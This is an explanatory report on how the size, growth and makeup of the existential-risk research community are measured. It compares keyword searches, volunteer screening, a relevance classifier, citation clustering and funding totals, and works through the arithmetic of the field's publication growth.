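# The size, growth and composition of the existential-risk research community

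## What counts as existential-risk research, and who counts as doing it?

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers study how such events might happen, how likely they are, how bad they would be and what could prevent them. The dangers usually include nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence. The researchers are philosophers, computer scientists, climate modellers, biologists and policy analysts who work in universities, charities, think tanks and companies. No journal covers the whole field, and many people whose work bears on these dangers would not call it existential-risk research. Estimates of the field's size therefore depend on which work and which people are counted, and reasonable choices give very different answers.

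### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is a personal risk that the owner can endure, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. At the scale of a country or a people, a recession is endurable and genocide is terminal. An existential risk threatens all of humankind with a terminal outcome, which Bostrom defines as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

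Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be permanent, so it excludes catastrophes from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

The word "potential" has been more disputed because it includes outcomes that kill nobody, such as a civilisation that survives but never develops further. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, a critique from inside the field, point out that on Bostrom's account humans could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe if their technology stood still. They doubt that many people would agree, and they want researchers to separate the study of extinction and catastrophe from the question of which futures are worth having. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential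 Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, avoid the word and refer instead to human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Someone who studies permanent technological stagnation therefore counts as an existential-risk researcher under Bostrom's definition, but probably not under Sundaram and Mani's.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) used it loosely for anything that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. In their view, a disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, would be too small, while one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would be large enough. They deliberately left the range in between vague and saw no need yet for an exact cut-off. Later writers, such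 as Sundaram and Mani, often treat 10 million deaths as the defining threshold.

Later definitions set much higher thresholds. Sundaram and Mani trace one popular threshold, the death of at least 10% of the world's population, to a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Today that would mean more than 800 million deaths. A 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues sets the threshold at 25% and also requires severe disruption of critical systems such as food. On the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 100 million people, about 5.4% of everyone then alive. That makes it a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard but leaves it well below both later thresholds.

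Existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks. The same hazard can lead to either kind of outcome. A nuclear war, for example, might kill a tenth of humanity, or it might cause a collapse that left nobody able to rebuild. The two terms are therefore usually used together, and most attempts to measure the field cover both.

### How a named field grew up

Scientists worried about human extinction long before the subject had a name. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn the public about those weapons. But *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field (Beard and Torres, 2024), dates its beginning as a unified area of research to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which looked at all the dangers together where earlier authors had mostly taken them one at a time. Bostrom founded the Future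 of Humanity Institute, now closed, at Oxford in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in the United States in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 (Sundaram and Mani, who work there, give 2011), and the Future of Life Institute, also American, in 2014. Much of the money and many of the recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 around the question of how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. More recently, people from disaster studies, the earth sciences and public policy have joined, which has made the field broader and its boundaries harder to define.

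### Publications, people and money

A would-be measurer can count what the field publishes, who works in it or what it spends.

Publications are the easiest to count, because databases already index them. The databases cover journals and academic books well, but they cover grey literature (reports, forum posts and other work outside those channels) badly. This gap is serious in existential-risk research. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) note in their statistical review of the field's publications, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, that much technical research on advanced AI appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum. They cite an earlier attempt to gather AI research from many sources, which found only a small fraction of it in traditional academic channels. Sundaram and Mani add that some work circulates only as shared Google documents. A publication count will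 therefore understate the work on AI more than, say, the work on food supply after a catastrophe, and the size of the error is unknown. Counting publications also gives a ten-page essay the same weight as a modelling study that took four people three years.

Researchers are hard to count because so few are labelled as working on existential risk. An institute's staff page lists names, but Sundaram and Mani found that very few institutions use either term explicitly, and that think tanks and research centres do relevant work without attributing it to the field. A count can easily miss a specialist in engineered pathogens at a school of public health. It can also miss a philosophy professor who spends one day a week on the subject, and a plain headcount that includes the professor will count them the same as a full-time researcher.

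The standard remedy for the part-time problem is the full-time equivalent, or FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to research statistics, defines it separately from headcount. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE*, an entry in the United Nations trade body's statistical glossary, gives the calculation as a ratio:

FTE = hours spent on research in a period ÷ hours conventionally worked in that period

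If an institute has three full-time researchers, two doctoral students who spend half their time on existential risk, and a professor who spends a fifth, its headcount is six and its FTE is 3 + (2 × 0.5) + 0.2 = 4.2. The OECD manual also separates an organisation's employees from its outside contributors, which helps avoid double-counting when two institutes list the same affiliate.

Without timesheets, the accuracy of an FTE figure depends on someone's estimates of the fraction of time each person spends on existential-risk research. Measuring in FTEs also doesn't settle which hours count. If a virologist spends a year on a vaccine platform that would help against both ordinary influenza and an engineered plague, the right FTE figure for that year could be 0, 1 or anything in between.

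Funders publish exact grant amounts, but estimates of total funding depend on which grant labels are counted. Cremer and Kemp added up what Open Philanthropy, the field's best-known grantmaker, had given by December 2021 under three headings in its database: over $37 million for global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $196 million for potential risks from AI. Counting all three gives $332 million, about nine times the total for the first heading alone. The better figure presumably lies between the two, because, as Cremer and Kemp note, not all of the AI grants concern existential risk. They also list a $55 million donation that set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank whose name doesn't mention risk. That donation is larger than the total under the "global catastrophic risks" heading.

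Unlabelled spending is harder still to find. Universities do not record what share of a professor's salary pays for time spent thinking about extinction, and public-health budgets do not separate spending on the worst pandemics from spending on ordinary ones. Totals based on philanthropic grants omit all of this spending.

### Narrow and broad counts

Most disagreements about the size of the field arise from the choice between a narrow and a broad count. A narrow count includes only the work, people or money explicitly aimed at existential or global catastrophic risk. A broad count also includes relevant work done under other names.

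In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight, cool the planet and ruin harvests. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated the climate after a nuclear war, and in 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used the resulting climate data to simulate the effects on the food system. Little research seems to bear more directly on whether a nuclear war could become a global catastrophe. Yet Jehn and colleagues, who collected documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", give both studies as examples of work their collection probably lacks. Research on nuclear war is decades older than either term, and the researchers who do it have their own community and have never needed those terms. A broad count of existential-risk researchers would therefore include nuclear-winter modellers who don't use the terms, while a narrow count would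 leave them out.

The narrow count is also imperfect, because it depends on authors' aims, while databases can only be searched for phrases, which do not always reflect those aims. For example, the keyword search missed a 2024 paper on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war because the paper uses neither term. Its lead author, Jehn, works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit organisation that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Jehn therefore belongs in any narrow headcount, even though the paper is missing from the narrow count of publications. Keyword searches can also include irrelevant papers, such as those about the "existential risk" to an industry or a single patient.

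A broad count avoids these accidents of wording but has no obvious limit. Jehn and colleagues suggest connecting the field to neighbouring work, including studies of simultaneous harvest failures, climate tipping points, the collapse of past societies, war between great powers and the habitability of planets around other stars. Some of this work is plainly relevant, but if all of it counts, it is hard to say why most of epidemiology and much of climate science should not, and including them would make the field orders of magnitude larger. Someone has to judge relevance case by case, and two careful people could reach very different counts.

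A second researcher can repeat a narrow count and get the same answer, but the count is biased towards newer worries. Researchers on nuclear weapons and ecosystems had settled names for their work before 2002. Concern about advanced AI spread along with the vocabulary of existential risk, and Jehn and colleagues suspect that risks which became prominent in the last two decades are more likely to carry the label for that reason. A narrow count will therefore tend to overstate AI's share of the relevant research.

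### Why people want the numbers

Claims about the field's size were first used to show that it was neglected. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it was surprising "how little systematic work has been done". The notice for a July 2008 conference at Oxford, on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, referred to a "neglected area", and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) still described the issues as "poorly understood". The best-known comparison, also from Bostrom and repeated by Beard and Torres, is that over three decades scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction.

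The comparison with dung beetle research depends on a narrow count of existential-risk research. If the count included work on nuclear strategy, pandemics and climate change, it would exceed the literature on dung beetles. The narrow count is still defensible if the complaint is that few people compare the risks with one another, since specialists in a single risk are then rightly left out. Bostrom and Cirkovic argued that the risks should be studied together, partly because they share mechanisms (asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the air) and partly because people who study dangers singly may fixate on the one or two that have caught the public's imagination. But it is false that few people work on preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

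Funders and people choosing careers use the figures for a different purpose, to judge how neglected each risk is. Effective altruists commonly compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglect matters because an extra researcher or an extra million dollars should achieve more where few people have worked before. The right count for this purpose is broad, including people who work on a risk whatever they call themselves. It should also be separate for each risk and, where possible, measured in FTE or dollars. Beard and Torres report that this reasoning led many in the movement to put AI safety first, since it looked more neglected than nuclear security or climate change. A donor who relied on a narrow count would find only a handful of people working on climate change as an existential risk, and might fund climate research in the mistaken belief that it was neglected, when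 it is one of the most crowded areas of science.

Critics of the field's makeup need a third boundary, drawn around the self-described community, whose members advise governments and the United Nations in the name of existential risk and whose assumptions shape that advice. Cremer and Kemp object that the field's main centres cluster in a few elite universities, that most of it sits in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that billionaires and millionaires supply a disproportionate share of its money. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), by researchers in the field, includes the question of how diverse it is. A narrow count roughly captures this community if it covers institutes and funders as well as keywords. A broad count would add epidemiologists, climate scientists and arms-control specialists from many more countries. This would make the field look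 much more diverse, but it would not answer Cremer and Kemp's objection, because most of the people added have no say in what the institutes study or recommend.

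## How are the field's publications found and counted?

The three main counts of existential-risk publications all begin with a keyword search of a database. They differ in the database, the keywords, and how the researchers then removed irrelevant papers.

### Searching by keyword

The oldest of the three is TERRA, the Existential Risk Research Assessment, a bibliography run from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues explain how they built it in *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (2024), a reprint of a paper first published in December 2019. The paper's figures describe the bibliography as of 31 August 2018.

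The researchers started with the bibliography of a report called *Global Challenges* and searched Scopus, a commercial database of scholarly publications, for its keywords. When the search missed a paper that was in both the bibliography and Scopus, they added a keyword that would find it, unless every candidate was too general. The final search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, and used 29 words and phrases. Some are terms from the field, such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", but others are ordinary English, such as "doom", "apocalypse" and "end of the world". They also searched reference lists for eight of the phrases, which can find papers that cite work on existential risk without using the term. By August 2018, their database held 12,635 publications.

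Jehn and colleagues searched for far fewer phrases but covered more of each document. On 3 July 2024 they downloaded every record in OpenAlex, a free database, that contained "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where OpenAlex had it, the full text. The search returned 3,437 documents.

Sundaram and Mani included a quick count in their review, a basic introduction to the subject which the United Nations and the International Science Council commissioned. They searched for the same two phrases separately in Scopus and in Web of Science, the other large commercial database. Scopus returned 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", and Web of Science returned 244 and 76, all up to 2024. A paper that uses both phrases appears in both searches of a database, so the number of distinct papers is between 455 and 586 in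 Scopus and between 244 and 320 in Web of Science. Sundaram and Mani call their analysis "crude", and they did not check each paper for relevance.

### Asking volunteers what is relevant

A search for "doom" returns many papers that have nothing to do with human extinction, so Shackelford and colleagues recruited people to read the titles and abstracts. Anyone could join through the website, and 51 people did. The 19 who assessed at least 500 publications each were invited to be co-authors. Eight of the 19 worked at CSER.

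CSER's published rules for these volunteers define a catastrophe as an event that causes at least roughly 10 million deaths, and an existential risk as one that would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. A paper qualifies if it deals explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of such a risk, even if it uses neither term. For example, an estimate of the chance that an asteroid will kill everyone qualifies, but a study of the geological traces of a past impact does not. A paper on disaster insurance qualifies only if the disaster is global and the losses are lives, not money. The rules also exclude papers about art, fiction or religion.

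By the end of August 2018 the volunteers had read 10,001 of the 12,635 publications. A paper enters the bibliography if at least one person judges it relevant, and 2,313 had qualified by then.

Shackelford and colleagues tested how much weight to give a single reader's judgment by looking at the 5,961 publications that two or more people had read. Of these, 1,722 were considered relevant by at least one reader, but only 628 by at least two.

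They also calculated an agreement score. A paper scores 100% if its readers all give the same verdict, and 50% if they split evenly. Among the 1,722 papers with at least one favourable vote, the average was 56%, which is hardly better than an even split. Across all 5,961 papers it was a much more respectable 87%, but the difference comes from the 4,239 papers that everybody rejected, each of which scores 100%:

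(4,239 × 100% + 1,722 × 56%) ÷ 5,961 ≈ 87%

The volunteers could easily agree to exclude a paper on medieval visions of doomsday, but they had much more trouble agreeing on which papers to include.

If votes across the whole database followed the same pattern as those on the 5,961 papers with several readers, a one-vote rule would put about 3,650 papers in the bibliography and a two-vote rule about 1,330. These figures are rough because the papers with several readers weren't a random sample. From November 2017, volunteers received a monthly email listing new papers that the project's software predicted would be relevant, and those papers attracted more readers.

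The number of papers with at least one favourable vote also tends to rise as papers get more readers. Of the papers with at least one reader, 23% had a favourable vote, compared with 29% of those with at least two. TERRA's bibliography could therefore grow without any new publications. Shackelford and colleagues also asked their volunteers to skip papers they were unsure about and to lean towards inclusion when they were torn. That is sensible for a bibliography, whose users can ignore an irrelevant paper, but it inflates a count of the field's publications.

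Agreement varied by risk. It was highest for papers on biotechnology, at 74%, and also above average for artificial intelligence, climate change, natural pandemics and dangers from space. For war and terrorism, ecosystem failure and geological disasters, it was not significantly different from the average. A count of existential-risk papers on nuclear war is thus less reliable than a count of those on AI. Shackelford and colleagues suggest that people may see some risks as more typical of the field, but they warn that their volunteers were not a representative sample of researchers.

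### Training a classifier on the verdicts

Reading abstracts is slow, so Shackelford and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict which papers the volunteers would judge relevant. They set aside papers without abstracts and randomly assigned 80% of the rest to training and 20% to testing. The network used the first 200 words of each abstract, turned each word into a list of numbers that reflects its relation to the words around it, and estimated the probability that the paper was relevant.

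Someone then has to choose how high the probability must be before the program flags a paper. Two measures describe what any choice costs:

precision = relevant papers flagged ÷ all papers flagged

recall = relevant papers flagged ÷ all relevant papers

A low threshold catches nearly all the relevant publications but also many irrelevant ones. Raising it excludes more of the irrelevant publications but also misses more of the relevant ones. Shackelford and colleagues offered three settings and applied each to 2,758 publications that nobody had yet read. The figures for precision and recall come from the test papers, so the last column is an estimate.

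| Setting | Recall | Precision | Papers flagged, of 2,758 | Probably relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall setting, a volunteer would have to read fewer than half of the new papers and would miss about 4% of the relevant ones. This would save time for someone compiling a reading list, but three out of four flagged papers would still be irrelevant, so counting all 1,258 of them would overstate the number of relevant papers about fourfold. CSER keeps the machine's predictions in a separate list until a person has checked them, so its bibliography of 2,313 papers includes only those that people have judged relevant.

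The 96% recall was measured against papers that volunteers had marked as relevant, and the volunteers often disagreed. More importantly, the figure covers only papers that the keyword search had already found. A paper that contains none of the keywords never reaches the classifier, so missing it does not lower the measured recall.

### Grouping papers by what they cite

Jehn and colleagues sorted their 3,437 documents into groups and judged each group as a whole, rather than each document. They formed the groups using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. Two papers that cite the same studies of nuclear winter and grain storage are probably about related topics, even if their titles have no words in common.

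A plain tally of shared references would give too much weight to famous works. Papers on quite different subjects cite Bostrom's 2002 article for its definition of existential risk, so the fact that two papers both cite it reveals little about either. Jehn and colleagues therefore used fractional counting, in which each shared reference adds one divided by the number of times that the whole dataset cites it. Suppose two papers share three references, and the dataset cites the first 10 times, the second 5 times and the third only twice. The strength of the link between the papers is

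1/10 + 1/5 + 1/2 = 0.8

A plain count would give 3. The third reference, which no other document in the dataset cites, supplies more than half of the strength, and the popular first one supplies an eighth. A document's total link strength is the sum of the strengths of its links to all the others, and it can never exceed the document's number of references.

The researchers fed these links into VOSviewer, a standard bibliometrics program, which divides a network into clusters whose members are more closely tied to one another than chance would predict. They discarded documents that shared no references with the main group, documents with a total link strength below two, and clusters with five or fewer members. All nine authors then read the titles and abstracts and wrote their own descriptions of the clusters before agreeing on names. They dropped eight clusters that most of them thought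 had nothing to do with global catastrophic or existential risk. After a closer reading, they dropped three more small clusters that held very few relevant documents. The remaining ten clusters, on subjects from AI to food security, contained 1,105 documents, about a third of the number originally collected.

Voting on clusters is much quicker than voting on papers, but it discards relevant papers in rejected clusters and keeps irrelevant ones in accepted clusters. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that their final set still contains some false positives, as well as papers that mention the risks only in passing. Documents for which OpenAlex has no reference list cannot be coupled, so they drop out however relevant they are. To guard against serious losses, Jehn and colleagues looked through the unconnected documents by hand, and they discuss a small selection separately. They do not estimate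 how many relevant papers they missed or how many irrelevant ones they kept, so the precision of their set of 1,105 cannot be compared with TERRA's.

### Why the totals differ

| Count | Database | Search terms | Up to | Found | Kept after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford and colleagues | Scopus | 29 phrases, plus 8 in reference lists | August 2018 | 12,635 | 2,313, with a fifth unread |
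| Jehn and colleagues | OpenAlex | Two phrases, including full text | July 2024 | 3,437 | 1,105 |
| Sundaram and Mani | Scopus | The same two phrases, separately | 2024 | 455 and 131 | Not screened |
| Sundaram and Mani | Web of Science | The same two phrases, separately | 2024 | 244 and 76 | Not screened |

Searches for the same two phrases, up to nearly the same date, returned 3,437 documents in OpenAlex and at most 320 in Web of Science, more than a tenfold difference. OpenAlex returned between six and eight times as many documents as Scopus.

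Part of the gap comes from differences in what each database covers. When Sundaram and Mani searched both Scopus and Web of Science for identical phrases, Scopus returned 1.9 times as many documents for "existential risk" and 1.7 times as many for "global catastrophic risk". Coverage probably doesn't account for most of the remaining gap between Scopus and OpenAlex, since Jehn and colleagues describe OpenAlex as similar in scope to the commercial databases.

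Full-text search is probably the bigger cause. Sundaram and Mani do not report which fields they searched, but an ordinary Scopus search covers titles, abstracts and keywords. Jehn and colleagues also searched the body of a document whenever OpenAlex had it. Their search could therefore count an article on insurance law that mentions existential risk only once, in the body, which an ordinary Scopus search would miss.

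Full-text searches return more false positives, and "existential risk" is especially prone to them because writers also use the term for threats to an industry or a patient. After Jehn and colleagues screened their results, 1,105 documents remained, only about twice the Scopus total. This comparison slightly understates the gap, because the Scopus results were not screened and some of them must be irrelevant too.

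"Global catastrophic risk" is a more precise search term than "existential risk" because, as Jehn and colleagues observe, hardly anyone outside the field uses it. Searching for that phrase alone would avoid most of the papers about ailing industries, but it finds just 131 documents in Scopus and misses work that refers only to existential risk. The choice of keywords, like the classifier, therefore involves a trade-off between precision and recall.

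TERRA shows how much the keywords matter. Its search found 12,635 publications in Scopus by August 2018. Sundaram and Mani searched the same database about six years later and found at most 586, even though the literature had grown in the meantime. TERRA found more because of its 29 phrases and its search of reference lists. Measuring the field's growth therefore requires a single search, repeated or broken down by year, rather than a comparison of different teams' totals.

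The largest raw total is about forty times the smallest, but the two teams that removed irrelevant papers were left with much closer totals of 1,105 and 2,313. Roughly a thousand documents by mid-2024 seems a reasonable estimate for work that uses the field's own vocabulary. TERRA's figure is higher, despite its earlier date, because its rules admit papers that never use that vocabulary and require only one vote to admit a paper.

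### What the searches miss

False negatives, meaning relevant papers that a search fails to find, are harder to deal with than false positives because they don't appear in the results, where they could be inspected. Jehn and colleagues give some examples they happen to know of. These are several papers on who might be able to cause a global catastrophe deliberately, a central subject in the field. They discuss global catastrophic risk, but not in their titles or abstracts, and OpenAlex probably didn't have the full texts.

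Other papers, like the seaweed paper, never use the terms. A researcher who tests a pandemic measure out of worry about extinction might see no reason to mention extinction in a technical paper on how well the measure works. Some omitted work comes from people outside the community. A group at the University of Helsinki studies shocks to the world's food supply that could amount to a global catastrophe. The 2006 Stern Review, on the economics of climate change, discusses possible human extinction as a reason to give future welfare less weight. Jehn and colleagues name both as relevant work that their method tends to leave out.

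Under TERRA's rules, the papers on who might cause a catastrophe would qualify because they discuss the risk explicitly, but the pandemic paper would not, because it never mentions the risk. The volunteers also see only the papers that the search finds, and none of the 29 search phrases is specific to food supply, pandemics or climate. CSER says this was partly deliberate, because the literature on a single risk such as climate change is too large to catalogue. Shackelford and colleagues compared their results with the *Global Challenges* reading list, but they then added keywords to recover the papers they had missed. The list therefore can no longer serve as an independent test of how much the search finds, and the share of the relevant literature it captures is unknown.

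Grey literature is a separate problem that better keywords would not solve. OpenAlex generally omits newspaper articles and blogs because they lack a DOI, the permanent identifier that academic publishers give to each document. Jehn and colleagues missed, for example, a BBC article by Luke Kemp, a member of their own team, about the people and organisations most likely to bring about a catastrophe. Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where researchers in the field often publish, are missing for much the same reason. Scopus is even more restrictive. It consists mainly of journal articles and lacks many books, including *Our Final Century* by the astronomer Martin Rees, one of the best-known works on the subject. Shackelford and colleagues advise readers to use TERRA together with hand-compiled bibliographies.

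These omissions make the counts too low, and the false positives make them too high. There is no reason to think the two errors cancel out. They also affect different kinds of work, so they distort the apparent makeup of the field even when the total is about right.

### Who did the counting

People inside the field produced all three counts. Jehn works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which is on the study's short list of institutions where the most prolific authors work. One co-author also works there, and three others work at CSER, which is on the same list. These five were among the nine people who voted on the clusters. The two most prolific authors in the results, Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, commented on drafts. Open Philanthropy paid for the research, and the published paper declares no competing interests.

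Lalitha Sundaram co-wrote all three studies and Luke Kemp co-wrote two, so the studies are not independent confirmations of one another.

Insiders are a good choice for their expertise, since an outsider might struggle to tell a serious paper on extinction from one that uses the word for effect. But insiders also have something to gain from the result, though it isn't obvious whether a large or small total would suit them better. A large total helps to show that existential risk is an established discipline, while a small one supports the claim that it is neglected and needs money. The split between risks is more sensitive than the total. A commenter who appears to be Jehn, writing beneath an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the study by Jehn and colleagues, asks Open Philanthropy and other funders to put more money into risks other than AI, and mentions that ALLFED is having to cut its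 programmes. A finding that AI dominates the literature helps that argument. Nothing suggests that this influenced the votes, and Jehn made the request in public.

The best protection is that other people can check the work. Jehn and colleagues have archived their data and code, and they print the exact query they sent to OpenAlex. Anyone who thinks they were wrong to drop a cluster can put it back and see what changes. TERRA's search terms and rules are also public, and anyone can download the bibliography. The review by Sundaram and Mani, hosted in Cambridge's repository, gives totals and charts but no list of the papers behind them. However, their searches are so simple that anyone with a subscription to the databases could repeat them in minutes.

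The process still depends on judgement, even with open code. The journal that published the study by Jehn and colleagues also put two anonymous referees' reports online. The first referee called the methods solid, but said that they depend on much "subjective" evaluation and that a second team would be unlikely to get exactly the same results. The second disputed the study's claim that the field concentrates on AI because of its origins, noting that the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* had only one chapter on risk from AI and that Bostrom's 2002 paper had a single paragraph. In response, Jehn and colleagues rewrote the passage and added more about the field's roots in the anti-nuclear movement.

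Peer review improved the paper's account of the field's history and policy influence but did not audit its count of publications. Neither referee questioned the choice of search terms, asked for a second group to vote on the clusters, or reported rerunning the code. The editor asked for minor revisions and accepted the paper in April 2025, according to the review record for Jehn and colleagues. The final version reports the same 3,437 documents and ten clusters as the first draft.

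## How fast has the number of publications grown?

The literature that uses the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. These figures come from Jehn and colleagues, who counted the OpenAlex documents left after screening. The average growth rate over those 13 years is

(150 ÷ 10)^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 0.23

or 23% a year, which doubles output in a little over three years.

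The growth rate depends heavily on the small 2010 figure. If that figure were 7, the same calculation would give 27% a year, and if it were 13, it would give 21%. Nine people voting on whole clusters of documents could easily miscount by three papers, and whether a paper comes out in December or January is also a matter of chance. A difference of three papers in 2023 would barely change the result. The growth is modest in absolute terms, with the field publishing on average about 11 more documents each year than the year before.

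Growth probably wasn't steady. At a constant 23% a year, the field would have produced about 750 documents from 2010 to 2023, but the ten clusters contain 1,105. The first half of 2024 might account for about 75 of the difference. The other 280 would have to date from before 2010, which seems too many for a field that published only about 10 documents in 2010. More likely, the field published more in the middle years than it would have at a constant growth rate, which would mean that it grew faster than 23% a year at first and more slowly later.

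### What the Scopus counts add

Sundaram and Mani plotted their Scopus results by year and found a "drastic increase" from around 2010. This confirms the timing in a second database, though they don't calculate a growth rate and their results include irrelevant papers.

TERRA, the Cambridge bibliography, points to much slower growth. Shackelford and colleagues write that the number of publications found by their search was rising "at an exponential rate". But the trend lines on their chart, which run from 1978 to 2017, are quadratic. If x is the year and y is the number of publications, the lines are

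all search results: y = 0.393332x² − 1555.64x + 1,538,163

relevant publications: y = 0.04247x² − 166.197714x + 162,574

In exponential growth, output rises by the same percentage every year. In quadratic growth, the yearly increase itself grows by a fixed number of papers, so the percentage rate eventually falls. The slopes of the two lines in 2017 are

all search results: 2 × 0.393332 × 2017 − 1555.64 ≈ 31

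relevant publications: 2 × 0.04247 × 2017 − 166.197714 ≈ 5

By 2017, then, the search was finding about 31 more publications each year than the year before, and only about 5 of the extra ones were relevant. The equations also give approximate totals for each year:

| | 2010 | 2017 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All search results | 427 | 625 | 5.6% |
| Relevant publications | 100 | 133 | 4.3% |
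| Relevant share | 23% | 21% | |

These totals are less certain than the slopes, because a small rounding error in a coefficient becomes a large one when multiplied by 2017 squared. The line for relevant publications adds up to about 2,200 papers over the 40 years, which is roughly consistent with the 2,313 in the bibliography in August 2018. The line for all results adds up to about 8,900, well short of the 12,635 in the database. It may cover only the 10,001 papers that somebody had read.

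Shackelford and colleagues also report a "rapid decrease after 2010", but don't say whether they mean all the results or only the relevant ones. Both trend lines rise throughout the period, but the yearly counts could still have climbed well above the trend by 2010 and then dropped back towards it. In that case, growth between 2010 and 2017 would have been slower than the table suggests, and perhaps negative.

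TERRA's line for relevant publications grows by 4.3% a year, far slower than the 23% for the series from Jehn and colleagues, who nevertheless say that TERRA mirrors their trend. The absolute increases are much closer. On a smooth 23% curve, their series would rise from 10 documents in 2010 to about 43 in 2017, an increase of 33, while TERRA's line rises by 34 over the same period. The two trends would be consistent if TERRA contained a fairly stable older literature of about 90 papers a year that rarely used the new terms, as well as the growing, explicitly labelled literature. The match may be a coincidence, since the figure of 43 comes from a smooth curve and not from a count.

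The reported decrease after 2010 remains unexplained. Jehn and colleagues may have looked at a later version of TERRA. The project's web page, CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, offers it as a download, and sorting that file by year could settle the question.

### Why TERRA's relevant share fell

One cause of the low share is the ambiguous search phrase "survival of human". *Concept Mapping for CSER's “TERRA” Project* (Haselwimmer, 2020) maps the search results, placing papers with similar wording close together. One corner of the map held 1,050 papers, mostly on cell biology and cancer, and no two reviewers had agreed that any of them was relevant. Many were there because of this phrase, which TERRA's designers presumably expected to find in papers about the survival of human civilisation, but which medical researchers use for human cells and organs.

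This explains why the share is low, but not why it fell. Irrelevant papers must have multiplied faster than relevant ones, and the trend lines imply that the number of irrelevant papers grew by about 6% a year between 2010 and 2017. This growth may have come from medical papers, from authors outside the field using other search terms, such as "existential threat" and "apocalypse", more often, or from both. Haselwimmer did not break the results down by phrase and year, so the contribution of each is unknown.

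### The dip in 2020

The series from Jehn and colleagues has a clear dip in 2020. The world's scientific output in Scopus rose by 6% that year, according to *Discovery* (2026), a report from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering.

Jehn and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 was responsible. The number of new documents rose in their pandemics cluster and fell or stayed level in all the others, which is consistent with researchers putting aside their usual subjects to work on the virus. Some may have advised governments or done other work that never became a paper, which would explain why the total fell. They also cite a 2022 study by Riccaboni and Verginer, who found a similar shift in the life sciences, where papers on COVID-19 surged in 2020 while those on other topics declined.

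The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The field published perhaps a hundred documents in 2020, so a typical cluster had about ten, and a fall of two or three in several clusters could easily be chance. The timing also fits poorly, because academic papers take a long time to appear (the article by Jehn and colleagues took more than seven months from submission to publication), so many of the papers published in 2020 were written before the pandemic. If researchers changed subject in March 2020, their output on existential risk should have fallen mainly in 2021. Checking whether the field's regular authors published on COVID-19 instead would be a much better test, but nobody has done this.

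TERRA's monthly lists of new papers provide weak evidence of a decline. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* shows 35 papers for the second half of 2020, compared with 42 for the second half of 2019. A difference of seven papers could easily be due to chance, and the lists are not a full count because a machine-learning model chose the papers.

The pandemic's effect on science as a whole is also hard to date. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) cites a 5% fall in world publications in 2023 and attributes it to COVID-19, but the Scopus totals from NCSES rose by about 1.5% that year. The dip in existential-risk research doesn't affect the 23% growth rate, which uses only the figures for 2010 and 2023.

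### How much of the growth is real?

Some of the fifteenfold increase from 2010 to 2023 would have happened without any growth in interest in existential risk, because scientists publish more overall. NCSES's *Technical Appendix* (2026) gives Scopus totals of 1.92 million articles for 2010 and 3.28 million for 2023, a rise of 4.2% a year. Relative to this total, the field's output grew ninefold, or 18% a year.

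The field's growth relative to all research depends somewhat on the benchmark. Tijssen and colleagues put growth in Web of Science publications at 5.5% a year from 2000 to 2021, and they cite other studies that put growth since the 1980s at 8–9%. Even at 9%, the field's share of publications would have grown by 13% a year. Correcting for worldwide growth may also understate the field's relative growth. Authors in China and India produced most of the worldwide increase after 2014, while American and British authors, who write around 60% of existential-risk publications, published about as many papers in 2023 as in 2014, according to NCSES. Compared with other research in its home countries, the field grew almost as fast as it did before the correction.

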